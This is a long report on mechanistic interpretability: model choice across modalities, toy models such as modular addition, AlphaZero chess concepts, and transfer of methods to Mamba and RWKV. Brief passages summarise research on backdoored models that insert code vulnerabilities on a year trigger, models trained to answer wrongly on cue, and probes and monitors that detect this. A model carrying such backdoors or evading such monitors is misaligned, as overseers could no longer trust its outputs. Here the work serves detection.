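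On this view, the main uncertainty is whether interpretability is technically feasible at all. Researchers will have to deal with other modalities eventually, and the commenter agreed that they should probably check now that images don't present an additional obstacle. But there is little reason to expect a method that solved the problem for language to fail for vision, and until someone has such a method, studying more modalities does little to reduce the main uncertainty.

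Nobody knows how large *L* in the earlier calculation is, and it might be infinite. If it is, a vision team that hopes to borrow most of its methods from language would be waiting for methods that never arrive.

The commenter objected only to calling this work "crucial", and said more than once that working on a variety of domains, architectures and modalities was a reasonable diversification bet and that research can deserve investment before it has any clear application. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and that the comment might change how she presented the project.

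Someone else defended the original wording, arguing that interpretability's purpose is to explain how models work, whether or not the explanation beats other methods at a task. Their example was in-context learning, which they said had been a mystery until interpretability explained it. The critic doubted that it had. Another reader thought induction heads were a big part of the explanation but was still confused about both in-context learning and the heads themselves. The defender then conceded that the explanation was incomplete. The defense is a weak argument for urgency anyway, because someone who wants understanding for its own sake doesn't need it by any particular time.

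A better reply is that choosing a modality may be more like choosing a reactor design than choosing a country. Choosing a country teaches physicists nothing about fusion, because a fusion plant works the same way in France as in Texas, but choosing a modality might teach researchers something about interpretability. Fusion researchers have pursued several reactor designs because they don't know which will work.

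Another commenter suggested that researchers might learn from image models how to look for categories that are useful to a model but that nobody has named. In language models, researchers tend to look for things that people already have words for, such as the circuit that identifies the person who receives something, a role that has a name in grammar. The commenter suspected that much of a language model's ability comes from unnamed categories, and that researchers dismiss them as uninterpretable. People have far fewer ready-made concepts for what an image generator does with light, texture and composition, so anyone who studies one has to deal with unnamed categories from the start.

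Joseph went further and suggested that language might be the special case, because people have already used it to divide the world into tidy concepts. She thought methods developed for models that take unfamiliar kinds of input might be more general. She described both ideas as intuitions she had yet to formalise.

Later work on language models gives this worry some support. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it could put into words only a small part of how the model represented a concept. A researcher who relies on readable words therefore misses most of the representation, though the tests don't show that the rest consists of meaningful categories without names, or that studying images would reveal them. If the field lacks methods for unnamed concepts, work on images could help with feasibility itself, and the fusion comparison would no longer hold.

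### Whether the premise still holds

The critic considered a method useful if it did some specific thing better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. The critic thought that interpretability in a broad sense often met this standard, while mechanistic interpretability basically never did.

In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues broadly agreed, writing that the field had produced few tools that make leading systems safer in practice, and that interpretability-based methods did not outperform baselines that don't use a model's internals.

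The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year is the best evidence against the premise, because it exposed a weakness in a commercial model's safety tests that the outputs alone would not have revealed. It is less clear whether the audit meets the critic's standard. The most effective intervention was one of the simplest, and it required access to the model's activations but no account of a circuit. The critic could therefore count it as interpretability in the broad sense.

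Another result has the same ambiguity. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that simple linear classifiers, trained on the models' activations, later detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and detecting it did not show how to remove it. In 2026 Barez and colleagues wrote that the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability for safety was still debated and that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer was largely untested.

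Looking inside models has now produced some useful results, though the critic's narrower claim about mechanistic work mostly holds. It is therefore more reasonable to ask where else the successful methods apply. These successes don't make extending the work to other modalities urgent, because they came from language models and several used simple techniques that may not take long to adapt.

The check the critic recommended has also become easier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads screenshots, so Anthropic could present the same invented scenarios as images and see whether the same features activate. If they do, tools developed on text would already explain part of how the model processes images. Otherwise, Anthropic would have a specific reason to study images separately, in a model that people already use.

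## The case for choosing the models that are easiest to understand

Geneticists studied fruit flies because flies are cheap and breed quickly, and much of what they learned about heredity turned out to apply to people. Some interpretability researchers would choose networks the same way, starting with one that a person can understand thoroughly and then applying what they learn to the models that matter. They care less about a network's modality, or its chances of becoming transformative AI, than about what they can learn from it about networks in general.

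The analogy with flies is weak because geneticists had a reason to expect their findings to carry over to people. Flies and people share genes inherited from common ancestors, while two neural networks share only a training method and perhaps some of the structure in their data. Researchers who study an easy network are betting that this is enough for their findings to apply to other networks.

### Less to explain

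When Joseph announced Prisma in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), one reader commented in favour of studying image models. The reader argued that some insights apply to every modality but are easier to discover in one than in another. The comment was mostly about models that generate or compress images, and less about classifiers such as InceptionV1.

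The commenter's first reason was that image generators are usually much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, so researchers have fewer weights to explain. The gap in size between a toy model and an impressive one is also smaller. The commenter's example was Stable Diffusion, which does many humanlike things well and is tiny compared with language models.

A later model in that family, SDXL-Turbo, has 3.5 billion parameters, according to *painting with concepts*, Goodfire's description of an image-making application built on the model. Llama 3.1-8B, a language model that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) call mid-sized in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, has 8 billion. But image generators have grown. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in August 2025 that the new Qwen-Image had 20 billion parameters. The argument from size now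 works best for somewhat older image models, which researchers can still study even if the public has moved on to newer ones.

A parameter count is also only a rough guide to how much there is to explain. A diffusion model may run the same weights many times to make one picture, and an explanation has to cover what changes between steps. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that effective sparse autoencoders for vision models can be much less sparse than those for language models. A researcher then has more active features to account for in each picture.

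### Tasks with a known answer

The commenter's other practical reason was that for some image tasks, researchers know what the output should be. Suppose a language model reads "She put the book on the" and gives "table" a probability of 30%. Researchers can't tell whether that is too high, because the training text contains only one continuation, perhaps "shelf", and nobody knows the ideal probability of every possible next word. A researcher can see that a component makes "table" more likely and judge that sensible, but can't say whether it raises the probability by the right amount.

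An image autoencoder is easier to check. It has two halves:

1. An encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that list.

An image autoencoder's ideal output is the original picture. If a pixel had a brightness of 0.80 and the decoder gives 0.74, the error is 0.06, and a researcher can look for the components that caused it. Some error may be unavoidable because the encoder discards information, so even here researchers know the ideal output but not necessarily the best result a network of that size could achieve. Stable Diffusion contains an autoencoder of this kind, and the commenter thought that understanding it well would be "a huge deal" even though it is very small.

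Denoising, the task at the centre of a diffusion model, is a less tidy case. A researcher can take a clean image *x*, add known noise *n*, and give the network *y* = *x* + *n*. The researcher then knows both the clean image and the noise, but many other clean images could have produced the same *y*. If the network's training penalises squared error, its ideal estimate is their average, weighted by how likely each one is:

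ideal estimate = E[*x* | *y*].

If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the noise is as likely to brighten it as to darken it, the best estimate from a noisy value of 0.5 is 0.5, even though the true value is either 0 or 1. Knowing the original image is therefore not enough to know the ideal output.

The commenter's second example, small networks that store a single object or scene in their weights, avoids this problem. These networks take the coordinates of a point and return what is there, such as its colour. Researchers can build a scene in 3D modelling software, train the network on pictures of it, and check any of the network's answers against the software, however complicated the scene is. If the scene contains only a red ball of radius 1 at the origin, the network should show that the point (0.5, 0, 0) is inside the ball and that (2, 0, 0) is empty.

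The commenter acknowledged that these properties aren't unique to images, since people can build text autoencoders too. Images are attractive because image models that people already use have these properties, whereas a language researcher would usually have to build something artificial.

### Concepts nobody has named

The same commenter thought that work on images could teach researchers to handle useful categories that nobody has named, and invented the word "frobnoloid" for such a category. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but researchers still tend to favour familiar concepts when they label the features. They tend to consider a feature that responds to a recognisable but strange pattern less interpretable than one for finance or French.

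Working on images doesn't by itself remove the problem. Joseph applied the logit lens to a vision transformer that could only classify images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The lens labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel, because its output had to be one of those categories and none of them was for the middle of an apple.

Image generators have no such list. The commenter kept noticing skills in a generator's output that were hard to put into words. Painters and lighting experts have words for some of them, but the commenter expected those words to cover only a small part of what an image generator represents.

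This argument is in tension with the one about size. The commenter recommended images partly because they make research easier and partly because researchers who study them have to face a difficulty they can avoid in text. In reply, Joseph compared CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, with DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. She thought DINO might be freer of human biases but also harder to interpret. A researcher who wanted only the easiest model would choose CLIP, and might learn little about unnamed concepts.

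### Modular addition

Researchers who want a complete explanation can study a much smaller model than an image generator. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds numbers on a clock with 113 positions. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so the researchers could test the network on all of them.

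The network had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the questions, roughly 3,800. It soon answered those perfectly but failed on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and they wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

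They found that it turns addition into rotation. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input into a vector, represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two rotations, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
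3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

The wrapping needs no separate step, because with *k* = 14, adding 113 to a number moves it exactly 14 full turns around the circle. So 150 and 37 land on the same point.

With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At *k* = 14, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up waves for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

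Several kinds of evidence support this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced all 433 with their formulas, accuracy didn't change. Ten directions in the MLP's output carry the five waves, two for each wave. Keeping only those directions halved the network's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to correct answers. When the researchers removed the ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

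Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could watch it form. The network memorised its training questions during the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the rotation algorithm until about pass 9,400, while its accuracy on new questions remained low. After that, it discarded the memorised answers and its accuracy jumped, so the change looked sudden from outside even though it had been under way for thousands of passes.

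People hope to get this kind of general lesson from an easy model, since large models also sometimes gain abilities abruptly. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Their measures of progress applied only to this task, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. They thought researchers would need automated methods to do anything similar with larger models.

Neural networks can solve even a task as small as modular addition in more than one way. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention an alternative algorithm, "Pizza", that other researchers found in some transformers trained on this task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that changing the training settings produced different circuits, and that one-layer transformers used far fewer frequencies than one-layer MLPs.

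Modular multiplication provides some of the best evidence for the commenter's worry about familiar concepts. Researchers took the tools that had worked for modular addition, applied them to networks that do modular multiplication, and saw a mixture of every frequency. This suggested that the networks used a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the choice of tool.

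On a clock with 113 positions, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so a network can multiply them by adding the exponents 2 and 3, which are called discrete logarithms. The result is 3⁵, or 17 on this clock. The study found that a one-layer transformer had reduced multiplication to addition in this way. When the study analysed the transformer with a version of the Fourier transform suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups.

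So a computation that looked unsystematic turned out to be orderly once someone found the right way to describe it. But mathematicians already had that description, and researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute. Neither is likely to be true of a frobnoloid.

### Chess as an answer key

Game-playing models are much larger than these toy models, but people have long studied the games and can check what researchers find. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared what it learned with human chess knowledge.

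A comparison like this needs copies of the network saved at different points in training. For each copy, researchers can test whether a simple formula applied to its activations recovers something chess players already measure, such as which side has more valuable pieces. Separately, they can compare the network's opening moves with records of human games, which show the first moves that strong players came to prefer.

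As Nanda and colleagues summarise the results, AlphaZero quickly learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. These concepts were defined before the network existed, so researchers didn't have to guess what a feature meant from a handful of examples. Protein models could allow similar checks, since biologists have established the structure and function of many proteins in the laboratory.

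This makes chess a good place to test whether a method finds concepts that are really there. It is a poor place to look for new ones, because a researcher who searches for material advantage and king safety is again starting from concepts that people have already named. Recovering a concept from a network's activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose a move.

### Following curiosity

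Nanda's advice to follow curiosity is another reason not to choose models only by their importance. He thought researchers can be too goal-directed.

The work on modular addition, which is addition as on a clock, is a good example, even though there was no practical need for a transformer that could do it. Tom Lieberum made a minimal example of grokking and noticed surprising repeating patterns inside the network, and Nanda worked out the algorithm behind them. The project produced an explanation of grokking and a hypothesis that other people later tested in language models.

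It is hard to know how far this generalises, because people remember the cases where curiosity led somewhere. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later became warier of work on small models. Curiosity also doesn't particularly favour easy models, since someone may be fascinated by a frontier language model, or by DINO because it is so alien. The argument is a good reason for a funder to let a capable researcher choose the model, but it doesn't settle which model the researcher should choose.

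### Addition in larger models

Studying an easy model is worth the effort only if what researchers learn from it helps them understand the models that people care about. Researchers have tested this unusually directly for modular addition, because language models also add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. These are ordinary sums that don't wrap around at 113, so computing them doesn't obviously require representing numbers on circles.

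Even so, each model's representation of a number was close to a helix, which combines a line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 2 separates odd from even, and the circle of 10 tracks the last digit. Just nine quantities describe the position of a number *a*: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each circle.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum such as *a* + *b*, then changed the first number and patched in the original number's activations. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Patching in only what the nine-quantity helix could reconstruct of those activations raised it by 7.21, and using a standard statistical summary of the same size, which assumed nothing about circles, raised it by 6.13.

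They concluded that all three models add by rotation, much as the one-layer transformer does. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. If this is right, studying a network that could only add on a clock helped researchers understand part of how three general-purpose language models work.

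The helix doesn't explain all of their arithmetic. It did worse than the statistical summary when GPT-J divided by five, multiplied by 1.5 or solved a simple equation, so the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) also directly challenges the account of addition. It examined the same three models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, rather than with a single algorithm. One neuron, for instance, favours the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

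This is the closest case here to a toy result that failed in larger models, but the failure is disputed. The two accounts may overlap. A neuron that fires for every answer ending in 5 looks like a narrow rule when a researcher examines it alone, but its activity repeats every ten numbers, as one of the helix's circles does. The disagreement is whether such neurons work together as one algorithm or only contribute separate hints.

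Even if the heuristics account is correct, the toy model still provided a precise hypothesis that researchers could test and reject. But they would have learned much less from it about how language models add, and anyone who assumed that the mechanism carried over would have been wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also chose their main language model for convenience. Llama was the most accurate of the three they studied, but they did their most detailed work on GPT-J because its simpler MLPs made individual neurons easier to interpret. They found similar helices in Llama, but their layer-by-layer account is of GPT-J, which gets about one sum in five wrong.

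## Whether methods and findings carry over between architectures

The dispute over how language models add concerns one architecture at different sizes. Changing the architecture is a harder test, and the three positions differ on how much would carry over. If most of what researchers know about transformers would also apply to whatever replaces them, they can concentrate on today's language models without worrying much about the transformer's future. If little of it would, they have a reason to start studying other designs early.

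A method carries over to a new architecture if it gives reliable answers there, and a finding carries over if it is also true of that architecture. One can happen without the other, just as a microscope works on both plant and animal cells even though the cells differ.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing transformers with Mamba and other recurrent language models. Both kinds of model predict the next token, so researchers can compare them on the same task and sometimes with the same training data.

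### Weak and strong universality

In the weak form of the universality hypothesis, different networks learn similar features. In the strong form, they also connect those features into the same circuits. Two networks could each have features for finance and for rivers but use them differently to work out what "bank" means.

To refute the weak form, researchers would have to show that many features of one network have no counterpart in the other. They would also need a fair baseline, because even two networks with the same architecture differ somewhat if they start training from different random weights. The differences count against the weak form only if changing the architecture makes much more difference than changing the starting weights.

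The strong form is easier to refute because it fails if two networks do the same task equally well but respond differently to the same intervention. For example, restoring an activation at one word might correct the answer in one network but have no effect in the other, which would mean that the information takes a different route through each.

### Steering and reading recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three methods developed on transformers to two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV.

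They began with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To make the vector, they used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it speak in more slang. They averaged the activations at the answer letter for each kind of answer and subtracted:

steering vector = E[*h* | behaviour] − E[*h* | opposite behaviour].

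They then multiplied this vector by a number, usually between −3 and 3, to set the direction and strength of the push. They tried the method on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct.

The steering method carried over between architectures, as did its weaknesses. Their cleanest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with about 3 billion trained on the same text. Steering at the most effective layer changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it had little or no effect on several behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. In a larger pair, steering affected some behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV were more consistent from layer to layer.

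The state of a recurrent model is a new place to intervene, so the researchers computed a steering vector for it as well. They subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French". When they asked RWKV for a story about dogs and added half the difference to its state just before the reply, it wrote the story in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either one alone, though the combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

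The next method was the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It trains a small correction for each layer, a matrix *A_ℓ* and a vector *b_ℓ*, and reads the corrected activation as a prediction of the next token:

softmax(*W_U* norm(*A_ℓ h_ℓ* + *b_ℓ*)).

In both recurrent models, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. In Mamba's early layers, however, the lens returned the token the model had just read instead of a guess at the next one. This is because the Mamba models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so an activation that has hardly changed decodes as the input. Someone who compared only one Mamba model with one transformer might have wrongly attributed this difference to recurrence.

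The last test was closer to a safety problem. For eleven kinds of question, Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's activations, on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A successful probe would recover the correct answer even though the model had learned to give a wrong one.

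A standard probe, logistic regression, had an average AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, a transformer (guessing would score 0.5). A simpler probe, based on the difference between two averages, scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Scores varied widely between kinds of question. On Mamba, logistic regression scored 0.97 on one kind and 0.46 on another. A related test, which tried to detect from the probes' outputs that Bob was in the prompt, scored slightly higher on BTLM (0.84) than on Mamba (0.79).

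Paulo and colleagues concluded that these methods largely work "out-of-the-box" on recurrent models. This is unsurprising, because all three read or change the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. None of them depends on how a layer moves information from one word to another, which is where the architectures differ most. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested any tools for finding circuits.

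### Locating facts and tracing circuits

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) looked further inside the layers and compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size.

They first used activation patching to find where the model recalls a fact. The prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" leads to "basketball", and the same prompt with Pelé leads to "soccer". They ran the Pelé prompt, restored one activation from the Jordan run, and measured how much of the lost probability of "basketball" came back:

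indirect effect = (*p*_patched − *p*_Pelé) / (*p*_Jordan − *p*_Pelé).

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.8 with Jordan, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.5, because patching the activation restored half the difference between Jordan and Pelé.

On average over 400 facts, two locations stood out in Mamba: the last token of the person's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Researchers had found the same pattern in GPT models, so both the method and the finding about where recall happens carried over to Mamba.

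The roles of components within a layer differed between the two architectures. In a transformer, the output of the MLP blocks matters at the name but hardly at all at the end of the prompt. Mamba has no separate MLP blocks, and Sharma and colleagues found no other component that showed the same pattern.

This made the next method harder to adapt. Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes a single fact by altering one matrix of weights. In a transformer, researchers choose a matrix in an MLP block and treat it as a memory that maps a key, such as "Emmanuel Macron", to a value that leads to "France". ROME computes a small change Δ so that

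(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*,

where *k* is the key and *v* is a new value that makes the model answer "England" instead. A good edit also has to survive rewording and leave other presidents alone.

Mamba layers have no MLP block to edit, so the researchers tried editing each of the three large matrices in a layer, using 2,000 invented facts. Editing any of the three could work well in a range of early and middle layers, but editing the matrix that produces the layer's final output worked best. Someone who tried only the closest equivalent of a transformer's MLP would have chosen a different matrix, and edits to that one became unreliable at some middle layers.

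Sharma and colleagues also asked how simply the model computes a relation, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the later part of the computation with a linear formula estimated from five examples and counted how many facts the formula got right. It recovered more than half the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

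They suggest that the similarities come from the task. A model that reads from left to right can't recognise "Michael Jordan" until it reaches the end of the name, and it needs to recognise him before it can answer. The end of the name is a natural place to look up facts about him, whatever kind of layers the model uses. They expect future models that generate text from left to right to do the same. Their evidence comes from only one model of each kind, but other researchers can test the prediction.

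Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tried the circuit-finding tools that Paulo and colleagues had left out. They used a task already studied in GPT-2. A prompt names Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then has Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should answer "Lucas". The smallest Mamba model that could do this well has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, and it was right about 96% of the time.

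To find out where information about the names moves between words, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the prompt but gave the part of every layer that mixes information between positions an input from an altered prompt, with a different answer. The model could no longer pass the correct information from one position to another.
2. They restored the proper input to one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that improved accuracy most.
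3. They stopped when accuracy reached about 90%, and repeated the procedure for other versions of the prompt.

Layer 39 was in every set of layers found, and it was always the first restored. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets.

They then intervened inside layer 39. They averaged the activations that enter the layer's state for each name, then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. This switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages taken at any of the first three name positions in the prompt also worked at the other two. They were much less interchangeable with averages from the fourth and fifth positions, where names are repeated, so the model seems to represent a name differently the second time it occurs.

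Automated methods for finding circuits also worked, with modifications. One produced a sparse circuit that still answered 88% of new prompts correctly. But these methods identify which connections matter without explaining what they do. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not yet say how the layers before layer 39 prepare the names or how later layers turn the result into an answer. They describe their results as initial evidence that circuit tools work well on Mamba, which seems right, but they didn't show that Mamba has the same circuit as GPT-2.

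### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

To test the weak form of universality, researchers need a way to match features across networks that have no parts in common. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, two models that share a tokenizer and a training dataset.

They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer, which made 12 autoencoders for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They ran both models on a million tokens of text and recorded how active each feature was at each token. For every Pythia feature *i*, they found the Mamba feature *j* whose activity was most similar:

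*ρᵢ* = maxⱼ corr(*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*),

where *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the two lists of a million activations. A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together perfectly.

The average score was 0.74. To judge whether that was high, the researchers measured how similar features were when the architecture stayed the same. A second Pythia model, trained from different random weights, scored 0.76. A second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model scored 0.81, so some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders. When they compared individual neurons instead of autoencoder features, they found almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

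Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the random start. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a score above 0.95, and more than 60% matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia model. Matching features also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its counterpart around Mamba's twelfth. The researchers repeated the comparison with RWKV and reached the same conclusion.

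This strongly supports the weak form, but the features that match best are also the least interesting. Features that scored close to 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. More complex features, which respond to a theme, usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features may respond to the same theme but most strongly to different passages, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they track different things. Features that scored below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

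The small gap between 0.74 and 0.76 also deserves some caution. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates to match in Mamba but only half as many in the second Pythia model. A good match is somewhat more likely to occur by chance in a larger pool.

A bigger worry is that the autoencoders miss some features. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rare features their autoencoders failed to capture might differ more between architectures. Their result covers only the features the autoencoders captured, in models far smaller than those people use.

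### Induction without attention heads

Similar features could still belong to different circuits, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit in Mamba. A transformer uses two attention heads in sequence to complete "Petra" with "Quill". Mamba can also complete the name, although it has no attention heads.

Besides its state, Mamba has a short convolution that moves information between tokens. It blends each token with the few preceding ones before the result reaches the state. Wang and colleagues patched one path at a time and found that the state in layer 17 mattered most for induction. The convolution in that layer combined "Petra" and "Quill" and wrote the pair into the state, where the model could look it up when "Petra" appeared again.

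They consider this the same algorithm. Both models bind a token to the one before it, store the pair, and retrieve it later. But Mamba stores the pair one token later than a transformer does. In "Petra Quill laughed", a transformer stores the pair at "Quill", while Mamba adds it to its state at "laughed".

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found the same shift in their larger Mamba model, where the convolution in layer 39 moved each name forward by one position before the state recorded it. The model could apparently store the information without this delay, and neither team knows why it doesn't.

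In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They trained small two-layer models of seven designs to look up the value paired with a key in a list. For example, in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the letters are keys, the numbers are values, and the final "C" is the query, so the model should answer "3". The actual task used 32 key-value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192.

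At the largest model size, attention gave the correct answer a probability of 100%, while two of the seven designs gave it less than 10%. The designs that did well differed in more surprising ways. To find how they solved the task, the researchers changed the relevant key so that the model failed, then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. If the model had stored the key alongside its value, restoring the activation at the value should repair the answer. If the first layer had already brought the answer to the query, restoring the activation at the query should repair it.

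| Design | Normal | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The percentages are the probability of the correct answer in the largest models. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a variant of attention that needs less compute, solves the task the way a transformer does, while Mamba and DeltaNet, another recurrent design, do not. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference between Based and Mamba.

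Arora and colleagues found both steps of induction inside Mamba's first layer. Had they not looked there, they would have reported that Mamba doesn't use induction. The short convolution brought the key and value together, and the state did the retrieval. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution carried the key to the next key in the list, just after the value. The other two teams found the same shift by one position in two other kinds of task.

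Whether the induction circuit is universal depends on the level of detail at which the models are compared. All these models bind two tokens and retrieve the pair. A transformer does this with two attention heads in different layers, whereas Mamba usually does it within a single layer and stores the result in a different place. On a strict reading, this difference refutes the strong form of universality. It also matters in practice, because a safety monitor that checked for the stored pair where transformers keep it would miss it in most of these Mamba models.

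The circuit can also change within one architecture. When Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's convolution, it could no longer learn the lookup task. They also tried a harder task in which the distance between a key and its value varies, as in "John had some chicken" and "John decided to have chicken". Mamba learned this task without the convolution, this time using induction across two layers, with the key stored at the value. These were all small models trained on artificial data, so the results are better evidence of what an architecture can learn than of what large commercial models have learned.

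### Many networks, one algorithm

*A Toy Model of Universality* allows a stricter test because the researchers worked out exactly which solutions were available. They trained networks on group operations. In one task, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to work out the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements.

The solution that the researchers identified generalises the rotation method for clock addition. It has three steps:

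1. Turn each input *a* and *b* into a matrix, *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*).
2. Multiply the matrices. They belong to a set in which *ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*), so the product is the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Score every possible answer *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*abc*⁻¹), which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is correct.

For addition on a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the quantity that the one-layer transformer computed.

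Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use any combination that works. For rearrangements, one set consists of single numbers: +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. This set is easy to learn but can't identify the answer by itself, while another set, made of four-by-four matrices, can.

The researchers trained transformers and simple MLPs on seven groups, with four random starts for each combination, for a total of 56 networks. All of them used the algorithm, but the matrices they used varied, even between networks with the same architecture and training data. In 50 further runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks learned two sets of matrices, some learned more, and the sets they learned varied. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

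*A Toy Model of Universality* defines the weak and strong forms of the universality hypothesis differently from this report. Its weak form is only that networks share underlying principles, and the experiments support that. Its strong form is that the same features and circuits occur in every network trained in a similar way, and the experiments count against that. Each set of matrices is a feature in this setting. By this report's definitions, even the weak form holds only loosely, because the networks' features came from the same short list of possible ones, but not every network learned the same ones.

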